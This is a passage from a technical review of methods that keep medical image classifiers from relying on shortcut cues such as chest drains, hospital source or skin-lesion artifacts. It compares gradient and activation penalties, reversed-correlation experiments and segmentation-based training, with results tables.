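One of those tests raises doubts about CDEP. On the handwritten digits with gray squares, CDEP raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points with correctly placed masks and by 17.8 with masks over an arbitrary rectangle that contained neither the square nor the digit. RRR raised it by 19.9 points with correct masks and 3.3 with arbitrary ones. On pictures of clothing with the same gray squares, CDEP gained 18.4 points with correct masks and 12.2 with arbitrary ones.

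Much of CDEP's benefit in these tests evidently did not depend on correct annotations. The same could be true of its small gain on ISIC images, since Rieger and colleagues did not report a comparison with misplaced masks. A useful control would be to move each mask to an ordinary area of skin and retrain the network. If AUC still rose by 0.02, the gain could not be due to marking the patches correctly.

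Incomplete masks were much less of a problem. With only the top half of each gray square marked, CDEP gained 17.9 points and RRR gained 19.6, almost as much as with complete masks. The gaps that Nauta and colleagues found in the ISIC masks may therefore have had little effect on the penalties. Counterexamples gained 20 points with complete masks but only 6.7 with half of each square marked, because the altered copies then still contained part of the cue.

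Developers may discover a cue only after training a model. Friedrich and colleagues simulated this by training networks on the gray-square images for 50 passes before applying the corrections. RRR, RRR-G and counterexamples still worked on both the digits and the clothing, but CDEP and RBR did not recover the lost accuracy. The methods may rank differently on skin photographs, which are much more complex than these images.

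### Later work with the archive

Outside programmers rewrote CDEP for a 2021 reproducibility challenge. Their project, *Re CDEP*, includes code for the skin cancer experiment. Its main page has instructions for running the code but no results to compare with the original figures.

More recently, *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* added artificial cues, either noise or small squares, to ISIC images and varied how strongly the cues correlated with the diagnosis in training. In the test images, the cues were equally common in both classes, so unlike the patch-free tests, these tests included malignant lesions with a cue that the network had learned to associate with benign ones.

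## Experiments that reverse the correlation between training and testing

No malignant lesion in the ISIC archive has a colored patch beside it, so Nauta and colleagues had to paste patches into images of malignant lesions to test their network's response. Other cues are easier to test because real images that break the correlation exist, though they are uncommon. For example, a hospital that treats most of the pneumonia patients in a collection also treats people without pneumonia. Researchers can therefore select images so that a cue appears with the disease in training and without it in testing.

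### How a reversed split works

Suppose 90% of the sick patients in a training set come from hospital A and 90% of the healthy ones from hospital B, while the test set has the opposite proportions. A network that recognized only the hospital would have an AUC of 0.90 on held-out images with the same proportions as the training set and 0.10 on the test set. A network that recognized only the disease would do equally well on both. Most networks use both cues, and the drop in AUC shows roughly how much they depend on the hospital.

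Viviano and colleagues built three tasks of this kind to compare GradMask, RRR and ActDiff. They also tested two other methods that use the same masks. One shuffles every pixel outside the mask in the training images and trains only on the shuffled copies, with no penalty. In the other, which is adversarial, a second network learns to detect from the classifier's activations whether an image is shuffled, while the classifier learns to prevent this. All test images were unshuffled.

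The first task used artificial images containing one or two crosses, and the network had to classify them by the number of crosses. In the 500 training images, a small box appeared in the bottom right corner when there were two crosses and in the bottom left when there was one. The test images swapped the corners, and the ordinary network's AUC on them was 0. Training on shuffled copies of the images solved the task, as did ActDiff and, with more difficulty, the adversarial method. GradMask and RRR stopped the network from relying on the box, but training was unstable and they never reached the best scores.

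### Enlarged hearts and pneumonia

For the second task, Viviano and colleagues trained networks to detect enlarged hearts in 5,542 chest radiographs from the NIH and a Spanish collection called PadChest. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from PadChest, and in testing 90% came from the NIH. The mask was a plain circle rather than a clinician's annotation. It excluded the edges of every image, where the researchers had noticed differences between the two sources, particularly around the shoulders.

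The third task was detecting pneumonia, and the cue was projection, the direction of the X-ray beam. The 2,696 training images came from a public competition for which radiologists had drawn boxes around areas of possible pneumonia. The researchers also made a version of each medical task in which the cue and the disease were uncorrelated in both training and testing. The table gives the average AUC over ten runs.

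| Training method | Hearts, reversed | Hearts, no correlation | Pneumonia, reversed | Pneumonia, no correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Shuffled copies only | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.75 |

On the heart task, the correlation lowered the ordinary network's AUC by 0.23, and the best correction recovered less than a third of that. Scores varied considerably between runs, so ActDiff's gain of 0.03 could easily be chance, and the gains from GradMask and the shuffled copies are borderline. RRR did worse than no correction. An overly strong penalty was probably not the reason, because the automatic search for settings chose the smallest λ allowed.

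The ordinary pneumonia network had an AUC of 0.20 on the reversed images, which is much worse than chance and close to the 0.10 that a network would get by using only the projection. ActDiff raised the AUC to 0.68, which appears to be the best result in the study. GradMask raised it only to chance, and RRR made almost no difference.

ActDiff also did the most damage on the heart task when there was no correlation to correct, and on the pneumonia task only the shuffled copies did more. A developer who applied it as a precaution could end up with a much worse classifier. The score for the shuffled copies may have been exactly 0.50 because healthy images have no pneumonia to put a box around. If the program therefore shuffled all of a healthy image, the network could tell the classes apart in training by checking for an intact patch. The boxes would then have acted as a shortcut cue, because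 only sick patients had them, and the network would have learned nothing useful about ordinary images.

### How much of the gain came from the penalty

Viviano and colleagues suspected that ActDiff did badly on the uncorrelated images because their search had not tried small enough values of λ. With almost no weight on the penalty, ActDiff should behave like ordinary training, so they searched again, allowing values down to 10⁻¹⁶. On the heart images, ActDiff's AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.93, as expected. On the pneumonia images it stayed at 0.61, although λ was now about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. They suggest that the small pneumonia boxes make the penalty strong even at tiny values of λ.

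That explanation is hard to accept, because a penalty with such a small weight should be negligible next to the prediction loss. On the reversed pneumonia images, the new search chose a λ of about 10⁻¹², yet ActDiff's AUC was 0.71, slightly higher than the 0.68 it had reached with a λ of 1.6. Something other than the penalty probably caused much of the improvement over 0.20.

One possible explanation is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. It was over 200 times smaller for ActDiff than for ordinary training on this task, but the search could have chosen a small rate for ordinary training too. Another is that ActDiff passes shuffled copies of the images through the network. Networks of this type keep running averages of the numbers they process and use these averages to rescale new images, so the copies might change the network's behavior even if the penalty has no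 weight. This effect would be larger for pneumonia, where the boxes are small and the program shuffles most of the image. Running ActDiff with λ set to zero would show whether the penalty contributed anything.

Choosing λ is a more practical problem. In the main experiments, the researchers chose it using *validation images*, which are held back from training to compare settings. These images also had the reversed correlation, but a developer who doesn't know about a cue may have only validation images that share it. Viviano and colleagues simulated this by giving the validation images the same pattern as the training images and fixing λ at 1. On the heart task, training on the shuffled copies still reached 0.78 and GradMask 0.74, against 0.64 for ordinary training. On the pneumonia task, every method scored below chance, and ActDiff (0.33) was slightly worse than ordinary training (0.37).

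The ordinary pneumonia network had an AUC of 0.92 on those validation images, so the developer would have had no warning. Viviano and colleagues recommend choosing λ on images from a different environment, where unknown cues are likely to differ as well. This is sensible, but it requires data from another hospital before training is finished, and a further source for a fair external test.

### Better maps without better predictions

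The researchers initially expected that a network with better attribution maps would also perform better on the reversed images. To test this, they took the most highly attributed pixels in each map, as many as there were in the mask, and compared the two areas using *intersection over union*. This is the area they share divided by the total area they cover together. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.

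On the artificial task, networks with better overlap also had higher AUCs, but even there the maps could be misleading. The network trained on shuffled copies was never given an intact box in the corner, so it couldn't have learned to connect the box with the answer. It classified the test images well, yet its maps still highlighted the box.

On the medical tasks, the relationship disappeared. ActDiff raised the pneumonia AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, while the overlap of its pixel-derivative maps with the radiologists' boxes fell slightly, from 0.10 to 0.08. GradMask raised the overlap to 0.17, the highest of any method, but its AUC was no better than guessing. For enlarged hearts, the shuffled copies gave the highest AUC but slightly worse maps than ordinary training. Maps made by integrating the derivatives, or by blanking out parts of the image, showed no consistent relationship either.

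Viviano and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to detect a pattern from the pixels inside the mask and then respond to similar patterns outside it. They caution that their training sets were small and the reversals severe, that their methods did nothing about cues inside the mask, and that methods without masks might show a stronger link. ActDiff is also a poor example of a successful correction with bad maps, because there are doubts about what its penalty contributed. The GradMask result doesn't have this problem, and it shows that a penalty can improve the maps without producing a usable classifier.

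Experiments on everyday photographs gave similar results. In *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, Chang, Adam and Goldenberg trained networks on a collection in which 95% of the water birds appear against water and 95% of the land birds against land. On test images with the backgrounds swapped, an ordinary network was 76.1% accurate. A moderate penalty on gradients outside the bird raised accuracy to 77.6%. A penalty 100 times stronger gave the best maps of any method but lowered accuracy to 72.4%. Across all the networks they trained, map quality accounted for only 8% of the variation in accuracy on the swapped images, but 40% on another collection.

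Chang and colleagues had more success when they used the marks to change the images. They used a generative network to paint over each bird with plausible background, then trained the classifier not to label the result as that kind of bird. Accuracy on the swapped images rose to 85.6%, but the classifier's maps were no better than the ordinary network's.

### Disease marks that leave out too much

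The drop in ActDiff's performance on uncorrelated images suggests that the area outside a disease mark may contain information a doctor would use. Parmar, Saab and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Background Information for Out of Distribution Generalization*, studied this problem with collapsed lungs. They trained on at most 1,170 images from the NIH and, instead of reversing a correlation, tested on four other sets, which came from different hospitals, from older patients, or both.

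When the masks tightly outlined the collapse, both penalties did worse than ordinary training on all four sets. Average AUC was 0.76 for ordinary training and 0.70 for ActDiff, while RRR was less than 0.02 below ordinary training. To find out what the outlines were missing, the researchers used recordings of where an expert had looked while labeling the images. The expert had looked at most of the lung area except its center, and especially at the top. A radiologist confirmed that the outer parts of the lungs matter most for this diagnosis, and the researchers then marked these parts in every positive training image.

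The wider masks raised ActDiff's average AUC to 0.76, about the same as with ordinary training. Enlarging the original outlines raised it only to 0.72. Including the clinically relevant background seems to have helped more than just including extra background, although the two kinds of mask may also have differed in size.

The penalties also needed more data to beat ordinary training. With the wider masks and 8,540 images for training and validation, the two penalties averaged an AUC 0.0135 higher than ordinary training on the four outside sets. Both did slightly worse than ordinary training on images from the original source. This pattern is what one would expect if the penalties had weakened a local shortcut, but the gain is small and comes from only three runs.

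The wider masks may have helped for a less encouraging reason, which is that they exposed chest drains again. A drain sits between the lung and the chest wall, so part of it usually lies in the area that Parmar and colleagues added to the mask. Because hospitals share this cue, a network that could use it again would do better on all the outside sets. Comparing patients with and without drains would have distinguished this effect from better use of the lungs, but the team reported only overall scores.

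### Seven artifacts on skin images

The radiology experiments changed one cue at a time, but skin images often contain several. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, labeled seven artifacts by hand in 2,594 ISIC images and 872 from an atlas used to teach dermatologists. The artifacts were dark corners, hair, rulers, ink, colored patches, and the borders and bubbles of the gel that doctors apply under a dermoscope. The three researchers worked in computing and engineering, and their labels recorded whether each artifact was present but not where it was.

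No artifact correlated more than modestly with malignancy. Bissoto and colleagues think networks may combine many weak cues, but they consider it more likely that the important cues are differences in equipment or procedure that people can't see. Networks trained to detect each artifact did so accurately, with AUCs between 0.85 and 0.98 on ISIC images.

The researchers then built what they call trap sets, in which artifacts correlated with diagnosis much more strongly than in the original collection, and in opposite directions in training and testing. They tried two corrections.

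The first method, a form of cropping, replaces everything outside the lesion with the corresponding part of an average training image. The second, called Learning Not to Learn, uses only the names of the artifacts. Seven small classifiers are trained to detect the artifacts from the main network's internal features. As training improves these classifiers, it also adjusts the features in the opposite direction, so that they contain less information about the artifacts.

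| Network and correction | AUC on trap set | AUC on atlas, dermoscopic images | AUC on atlas, ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, none | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| ResNet-18, background replaced | 0.624 | 0.705 | not tested |
| ResNet-18, Learning Not to Learn | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |
| Inception-v4, none | 0.526 | 0.785 | 0.634 |
| Inception-v4, background replaced | 0.558 | 0.724 | not tested |
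| ResNet-152, Learning Not to Learn | 0.545 | 0.784 | 0.701 |

Replacing the background helped ResNet-18 considerably on the trap set but barely helped the larger Inception-v4, and it lowered both networks' scores on the atlas. Bissoto and colleagues point out that hair, gel bubbles and even rulers often lie on top of the lesion, where this correction can't remove them. Learning Not to Learn left ResNet-18 near chance on the trap set but improved its scores on the atlas, including on ordinary photographs taken without a dermoscope. The ResNet-152 result is harder to interpret because there was no uncorrected ResNet-152 to compare it with. More training data and larger artifact classifiers didn't help.

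An outline itself can also reveal information. In a related test on the original ISIC collection, the researchers covered each lesion with a black rectangle and replaced the rest of the image with the average background. A network still reached an AUC of 0.67, presumably from the size and position of the rectangle. Lesion size can be a real sign of disease, but photographers don't keep the scale constant.

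### Penalizing activations instead of gradients

The weak results for RRR in several of these experiments raise the question of whether a better-designed penalty would succeed. Zhang, Williams and Toni (2023), in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, proposed TAP, a penalty for convolutional networks. Each layer of such a network produces a coarse grid of numbers, called activations, that keeps the layout of the image. A sticker in the top left corner mostly affects the top left of the grid. TAP uses distractor marks and penalizes the activations beneath them:

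(1/L) × Σ_l ‖ M_l · A_l ‖₁

L is the number of penalized layers. A_l is the activation grid of layer l, summed over the layer's pattern detectors after the ReLU, and M_l is the distractor mask, slightly widened and then shrunk to the size of the grid. Activations can't be negative after a ReLU, so the penalty is just the sum of the network's responses in the marked area. The network computes these activations anyway, so TAP adds little computation. ResNet-18 trained at 36.7 steps per second with TAP, compared with 38.5 without a penalty and 12.5 with RRR.

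Zhang and colleagues prove that reducing the activations at every grid position a pixel can influence is enough to remove that pixel's gradient in the layer. But in a deep network, one pixel may influence most of the grid, and penalizing all of it would also suppress the signs of disease. In practice, TAP penalizes only the area near the mark, so experiments must show how well it works.

The experiment used 5,232 chest radiographs of children. The letters ABC were added to healthy images and XYZ to images with pneumonia, then swapped for the test. A program placed the letters, so the marks identifying them as distractors were exact. The table shows F1 on the swapped images for three network designs. If two-thirds of the test images showed pneumonia, as in the collection overall, labeling every image as pneumonia would give an F1 of 0.80.

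| Training | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images without letters | 0.943 | 0.919 | 0.913 |
| Letters, no correction | 0.426 | 0.711 | 0.717 |
| RRR | 0.429 | 0.891 | 0.928 |
| RBR | 0.922 | 0.923 | 0.825 |
| TAP | 0.945 | 0.923 | 0.922 |
| TAP, marks made by a network | 0.935 | 0.898 | 0.904 |
| TAP, random marks | 0.302 | 0.666 | 0.875 |

TAP was the only method that worked on all three network designs, and it matched networks trained without the letters. RRR failed on DenseNet-121, but this is weak evidence of how the method performs at full strength, because the search selected a λ of one ten-millionth and the result was almost identical to no correction.

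The networks graded arthritis in 8,260 knee radiographs on a five-point scale, and the training images for each grade had a different set of letters. When the test images had random letters, uncorrected networks were wrong by about 1.6 grades on average. TAP reduced this error to about 0.6, close to that of networks trained without letters, while RRR reduced it only to about 1.2. Several failed networks in the study had the same error of 1.245 in every run, which suggests that they gave every knee the same grade and that doing so would work about as well as RRR.

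One of the RRR networks, a VGG-16, also shows that a gradient map can make a network seem to ignore a shortcut it still uses. With RRR, only 2% of the area covered by letters was among the quarter of pixels with the largest gradients, down from 66% without correction. But the letters' entire area was among the strongest activations in the last layer examined, and the network's error still rose from 0.3 to 1.2 grades when the letters changed.

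TAP protected the networks less completely when the cue was a bright or dark stripe near the edge of the image. It protected all three chest networks, but the knee networks' errors were still 0.07 to 0.22 grades higher than those of networks trained without stripes.

To avoid manual annotation, Zhang and colleagues used a network to make the marks. They set aside 1% of the training images, roughly 50 radiographs, before adding any letters, and trained the network on these. They then used it to mark the pixels in the other images that had almost no effect on its output. The network classified poorly, with an F1 of 0.67, but on the chest images its marks worked nearly as well as perfect ones and far better than random ones. On the knee images they worked only partly, leaving errors between 0.8 and 1.2 grades.

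This is evidence that marks needn't be perfect, as Friedrich and colleagues also found with half-marked squares. But the method needs a few images known to be free of the cue, which the researchers had because they added the letters themselves. If nobody has noticed the cue, a developer can't tell which images are clean, and a network trained on affected images would probably treat the cue as important and leave it unmarked.

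### Cues that no region can isolate

TAP succeeded because the cue was a few letters in a corner, away from the disease. A better penalty or a more careful annotator can't remove every cue this way. Suppose an annotator marks the heart in every radiograph, and a penalty makes the network's score depend only on the pixels inside the mark. If those pixels also reveal which hospital took the image, the network can still diagnose by hospital. In the example with hospitals A and B, a network that did this would have an AUC of 0.90 in training and 0.10 on the reversed test, and its penalty would be zero.

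Pixels near the disease often reveal the source of an image, as the audits of hospitals and MRI scanners suggested, so the circle in the heart experiment probably left plenty of that information. Projection can affect a diagnosis more directly, because a heart looks larger when the beam passes from front to back, and outlining the heart can't remove that effect.

Distractor marks have the same limitation. If a difference in brightness or noise covers the whole image, an annotator would have to mark all of it. An annotator could trace a hair that crosses a mole, but penalizing the traced pixels would also discourage the network from using the part of the mole in those pixels.

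Chang and colleagues point out that when a cue such as color affects both the object and its background, developers have to identify the cue before they can break its connection with the label. For color, they could then simply recolor the training images at random. Doing the same for a scanner's noise is much harder.

Another option is to choose the training images so that the cue no longer predicts the disease. In the experiments by Viviano and colleagues, ordinary networks trained on balanced images had AUCs of 0.93 for enlarged hearts and 0.76 for pneumonia. These were higher than any correction achieved on the reversed images, though the comparison isn't exact because the balanced networks were also tested on balanced images. Balancing needs no marks on the images, but it requires a record of the cue for each patient and enough patients with the uncommon combinations of cue and disease.

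## Training on outlines of the disease instead of yes-or-no labels

A network trained with an attribution penalty or balanced images still gives each image a single score. Developers can use experts' outlines of disease more directly by training the network to reproduce them. In this task, called *segmentation*, the network estimates the probability that each pixel shows disease, and the loss compares these estimates with a mask of the outlined area. The mask for a healthy patient contains only zeros.

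A shortcut cue helps a network less when the network is trained to outline the disease. If it marks a chest drain as a collapsed lung, the loss goes up, even if the image shows a collapsed lung elsewhere. With a yes-or-no label, responding to the drain in the same image would lower the loss. Saab and colleagues developed this argument mathematically and tested it on radiographs and skin images.

### Why tighter marks weaken a cue

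Let X_ij be the brightness of the pixel in row i and column j. Y_ij is 1 if the pixel shows disease, and S_ij is 1 if it belongs to the shortcut cue. The annotation gives the pixel a label Ỹ_ij, which may be less precise than Y_ij. A yes-or-no label amounts to setting Ỹ_ij to 1 for every pixel in a sick patient's image. A box drawn around the disease sets Ỹ_ij to 1 only for pixels inside it, and an exact outline makes Ỹ_ij equal to Y_ij.

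Saab and colleagues study how two quantities change as the labeled region fits the disease more closely. One is Var[X_ij | Ỹ_ij = 1], the variance in brightness among pixels labeled as disease. With a yes-or-no label, these pixels include diseased tissue, healthy tissue and the drain, so their brightness varies a lot. With an exact outline, they include only diseased tissue, so it varies less. Saab and colleagues use an earlier theorem to argue that lower variance leads the network to represent diseased images more consistently, whether or not the images contain the drain.

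The other quantity is the mutual information I(S_ij; Y_ij | Ỹ_ij = 1). It measures how much, among pixels labeled as disease, knowing whether a pixel belongs to the cue reduces uncertainty about whether it is really diseased. With an exact outline, every labeled pixel is diseased, so the quantity is zero.

The argument depends on two assumptions. First, the cue and the disease never overlap, so Pr(S_ij = 1 | Y_ij = 1) = 0. Second, outside the disease, a pixel's chance of belonging to the cue doesn't depend on whether the annotation includes that pixel. The second assumption fails for cues that tend to lie close to the disease, because a box around the disease would then contain more of the cue than an average piece of background. Chest drains don't fully satisfy either assumption.

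Saab and colleagues illustrate the argument with artificial images of 40 by 40 pixels, containing a faint 8-by-8 square of disease and a more conspicuous 12-by-12 cue. Their formulas and settings give these values for a sick patient's image:

| Area labeled as disease | Labeled pixels that are diseased | Labeled pixels in the cue | Variance | Mutual information, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image (yes-or-no label) | 4% | 9% | 9.5 | 0.006 |
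| 16 by 16 pixels | 25% | 7% | 9.0 | 0.030 |
| 10 by 10 pixels | 64% | 3% | 6.0 | 0.051 |
| 8 by 8 pixels (exact outline) | 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 0 |

The variance falls at every step, mostly near the end, but the mutual information rises about ninefold before dropping to zero. Saab and colleagues mention that a "slight increase" is possible and prove a decrease only once about 64% of the labeled pixels are diseased. The mathematics therefore supports exact outlines much better than boxes. Their plot of the artificial experiment appears to use the mutual information between the cue and the given label instead, which fell as the labels tightened.

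As predicted, the robust AUC of the networks trained on these images rose as the labels became more precise. The similarity between their internal representations of healthy images with and without the cue also rose, from 0.13 with yes-or-no labels to 0.89 with exact outlines, where 1 means that the two representations point in the same direction.

### Drains and collapsed lungs

For the radiograph experiment, Saab and colleagues used a public collection of 12,047 images, 2,669 of which showed a collapsed lung that experts had outlined. The skin experiment used the reversed ISIC split with seven artifacts. Every reported result is an average over three runs.

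| Annotation used in training | Collapsed lung, overall AUC | Collapsed lung, robust AUC | Melanoma, reversed split AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no label | 0.909 | 0.455 | 0.359 |
| Box | 0.924 | 0.720 | 0.305 |
| Outline | 0.933 | 0.820 | 0.727 |

On the radiographs, training on outlines raised robust AUC from slightly below chance to 0.820 but raised overall AUC by only 0.024, so a developer who checked only overall AUC would have seen little reason to pay for outlines. JTT and GEORGE, which use yes-or-no labels and try to infer which images contain a cue, reached robust AUCs of 0.559 and 0.634 on the radiographs and 0.444 and 0.514 on the skin images.

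The box and outline networks differed from the yes-or-no network in more than their labels. They had a different design and a learning rate 50 times as high, and they trained on randomly distorted copies of the images, which the yes-or-no network apparently did not do. These differences could explain some of the improvement from 0.455 to 0.720. The further improvement to 0.820 is better evidence that location helps, because the box and outline networks followed the same training procedure.

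Even with outlines, robust AUC stayed well below overall AUC. Saab and colleagues point out that the tip of a drain can lie inside the collapse, and that the position of the rest of the drain helps to locate it. They add that patients with drains may have larger collapses, which would mean that part of the remaining gap is not due to shortcuts.

Outlines take a clinician much longer to draw than boxes, so Saab and colleagues also tried using fewer of them. With only 600 training images, half of them showing a collapse, robust AUC was 0.656 with outlines and 0.654 with boxes. Both were about 0.20 above the yes-or-no network in the main test. Boxes would therefore have been the better choice at this size, but with 2,200 images, robust AUC was 0.749 with outlines and 0.715 with boxes.

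Two additional training methods helped when outlines were scarce. The first used images without outlines and taught the network to represent two altered copies of the same image similarly. With 600 outlined images, it raised robust AUC by two points, to 0.679. The second encouraged similar representations for all diseased pixels and raised robust AUC by four points, to 0.697. Saab and colleagues describe these gains as five points, which doesn't match their own figures. Neither method helped with 2,200 images.

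Other researchers still use the drain labels from this study. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) combines them with the same radiographs but reduces the experts' outlines to yes-or-no labels, counting an image as positive if it contains any outlined area.

### Why boxes failed on skin

In the melanoma task, the network had to fill in the outline of a melanoma and leave a benign mole blank. Training on outlines raised the AUC on the reversed split from 0.359 to 0.727. The best correction in the trap-set experiments by Bissoto and colleagues reached 0.624, though the networks were different.

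Boxes did no better than yes-or-no labels. Their AUC of 0.305 was slightly lower, but it varied so much between runs that the difference may be chance. Saab and colleagues found that the boxes covered roughly 50% more of the image than the outlines, so all seven artifacts overlapped considerably more with the boxes. The variance among labeled pixels fits this explanation. On the radiographs, switching from yes-or-no labels to boxes cut the variance from 0.99 to 0.47, close to the 0.42 for outlines. On the skin images, it fell only from 1.28 to 1.14, compared with 0.88 for outlines.

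The researchers compared the outline network's performance on test images with and without each artifact to see which ones still affected it. The gaps were largest for artifacts that lie on top of lesions. Hair always overlapped the lesion, gel bubbles overlapped it in about half of the images that contained them, and rulers did in about a fifth. Dark corners, which rarely touch the lesion, had the smallest gap. This pattern fits the non-overlap assumption, but hair and bubbles can also hide parts of a lesion, which would make the diagnosis harder even for a network that took no shortcuts.

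Saab and colleagues also acknowledge that outlines do little against a difference spread evenly over the image. For such cues, *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* proposes training the network without outlines. The network instead learns from a second network, called a teacher, which developers have adjusted on a small subset of task-relevant data.

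### Turning a mask into a diagnosis

A segmentation network outputs a map of probabilities, but a doctor may only want to know whether the disease is present. In *A case for reframing automated medical image classification as segmentation*, Hooper, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared several ways to convert the map into a yes-or-no answer. Saab and three co-authors of this paper had also worked on the study by Saab and colleagues.

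The simplest rule for turning the map of pixel probabilities into a diagnosis counts the pixels with a probability of at least 0.5 and calls the image positive if there are at least 100. To rank patients, it averages the probabilities of the pixels above 0.5 if the image is positive, and of those below 0.5 if it is negative. This rule worked about as well as training another network to interpret the map. It also had a higher average AUC than a multitask network, which learned to predict the outline and the diagnosis together.

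Hooper and colleagues also offer a reason why segmentation should need fewer training images. They compare pixels using *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, written D, which measures how different two probability distributions are. If y is 1 for a sick patient's image and 0 for a healthy one, they prove that

D[P(X_ij | Y_ij = 0) ‖ P(X_ij | Y_ij = 1)] ≥ (P(y = 1) / P(Y_ij = 1)) × D[P(X_ij | y = 0) ‖ P(X_ij | y = 1)]

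The left side compares healthy pixels with diseased ones, and the right side compares pixels from healthy patients with pixels from sick ones. If disease covers 5% of the average sick patient's image, the ratio in front is 20, so the difference between healthy and diseased pixels is at least 20 times the difference between pixels from healthy and sick patients. Segmentation therefore has the greatest advantage when the disease covers a small part of the image. But the proof treats pixels one at a time, while networks recognize patterns across many pixels, so we can't use it to predict how large the benefit will be.

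The researchers tested the approach on 19,237 chest radiographs, 2,750 skin images and 2,018 neck scans. An existing program, not a clinician, outlined the vertebrae in the neck scans. With all the training data, segmentation raised average AUC over ordinary classification by 2.6% on the radiographs, 0.6% on the skin images and 6.1% on the neck scans. With a tenth of the data, the gains were 10.0%, 6.9% and 2.8%, respectively. The gains with all the data fit the theory that segmentation helps more when the disease fills less of the image. Melanomas filled 26.3% on average, and the fractured vertebrae only 0.6%.

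The effect on shortcuts was much larger. On the radiographs, robust AUC was 0.84 with segmentation and 0.58 with ordinary classification, which agrees well with the earlier result from a different collection of radiographs. Segmentation still had the higher overall AUC when both tasks used the same underlying network, so its advantage didn't come only from a better network design.

The segmentation network's detection rate also varied less with the location of the collapse. The ordinary classifier found 92% of collapses in the lower right of the chest but only 71% in the upper left, whereas the segmentation network found 87% to 94% in every region.

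A segmentation network marks where it found the disease, so its users can check whether a correct diagnosis was based on the right part of the image. On the neck scans, the network detected 74% of fractures, but only 55% when it also had to mark the correct place, so it had marked the wrong part of the neck in about a quarter of the fractures it detected. On the radiographs, the same requirement lowered the share of collapses found only from 87% to 85%.

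Hooper and colleagues recommend segmentation only when the disease occupies a limited region and the background shouldn't affect the diagnosis. They exclude tasks such as estimating a patient's age from the bones, because there is no particular region to outline. Skin cancer may not meet the second condition, because the skin around a lesion may contain useful information.

### Blanking the skin around a lesion

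Researchers can also use outlines to remove cues from images before an ordinary classifier receives them. Maron, Hekler and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification*, trained a segmentation network to find the lesion, removed the surrounding skin, and then trained a second network to distinguish melanomas from moles. They did this separately for a set of ISIC images and for HAM, which contains fewer artifacts.

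The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, over five runs. PH2 is a collection from a Portuguese hospital.

| Test images | HAM-trained, full image, % | HAM-trained, lesion only, % | ISIC-trained, full image, % | ISIC-trained, lesion only, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held back from the training collection | 89.4 | 87.6 | 80.0 | 77.1 |
| The other training collection | 58.9 | 61.0 | 76.5 | 74.1 |
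| PH2 | 63.2 | 84.4 | 83.7 | 86.4 |
| Two German clinics | 75.7 | 71.1 | 74.6 | 68.7 |

Removing the skin lowered accuracy in five of the eight comparisons. The only large gain was for the HAM-trained network on PH2, where most images have black corners. With the full images, this network correctly classified only 30.9% of the PH2 moles. Cropping the images just enough to remove the corners raised this to 65.8% and hardly changed the share of melanomas found. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to associate black corners with melanoma, but note that cropping also changes an image's resolution and may cut off part of the lesion.

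Maron and colleagues suggest that poor outlines may explain the losses at the German clinics, but they had no correct outlines to compare them with. The ISIC-trained network's AUC there rose from 0.814 to 0.880 when it received only the lesion. It evidently ranked the lesions better but lost accuracy because its cut-off no longer suited its scores.

The outlines also affected the classifiers' accuracy. When the team replaced the segmentation network's outlines for the PH2 images with ones drawn by an expert dermatologist, balanced accuracy fell from 84.4% to 82.0% for the classifier trained on HAM and from 86.4% to 76.1% for the one trained on ISIC. The dermatologist's outlines weren't necessarily worse, since both classifiers had trained on images cut out by a program and may have come to depend on how smooth its edges were or how much skin it left around the lesion.

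Mahbod, Tschandl and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Skin Lesion Segmentation*, tested several uses of expert outlines on the ISIC 2017 collection, with 2,150 images for training and 600 for testing. None significantly improved melanoma detection, and removing the entire background significantly reduced overall performance. Cropping the image to a box 1.4 times the lesion's size, which keeps some surrounding skin, significantly improved detection of seborrheic keratosis. Automatic outlines worked about as well as the experts' for this cropping.

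The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so performance may have fallen without the background either because the network lost cues that helped only within this collection or because it lost real information. Dermatologists use some of what surrounds a lesion. Mahbod and colleagues cite evidence that a lesion's color relative to the skin around it matters, and Maron and colleagues mention sun damage and extra blood vessels as signs of higher risk.

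### Shortcuts in segmentation networks

A segmentation loss controls which pixels a network marks as diseased, but not which parts of the image it uses to mark them. The penalties that Parmar and colleagues built on tight outlines probably made the network rely less on relevant parts of the lung outside those outlines. A segmentation network can still use those parts, but it can also use a chest drain as a cue to mark the dark area beside the drain as a collapse.

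*Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (Lin, Weng and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this problem with pregnancy ultrasound images. Sonographers label these images with text and place small markers called calipers on the structures they want to measure. The team trained a network on 3,775 images in which a doctor had outlined 13 structures, then used software to erase the text and calipers from the test images.

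They measured accuracy with the *Dice score*, which is twice the area that two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. A perfect match scores 100%. Erasing the markers lowered the score from 77.0% to 70.9% on views of the fetal head, from 82.1% to 78.9% on the abdomen, from 93.8% to 91.8% on the thigh bone and from 76.3% to 71.8% on the mother's cervix. Flaws left by the erasing may have caused some of the drop.

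Video recordings gave better evidence. In 110 examinations, the sonographer froze the picture before adding the markers, so the anatomy stayed exactly the same, but the network's outlines still changed. The average Dice score between its outlines before and after the markers appeared was between 82% and 95%, depending on the view. For a network trained on images without markers, it was between 95% and 99%. The second network was more consistent, but its outlines weren't necessarily more accurate.

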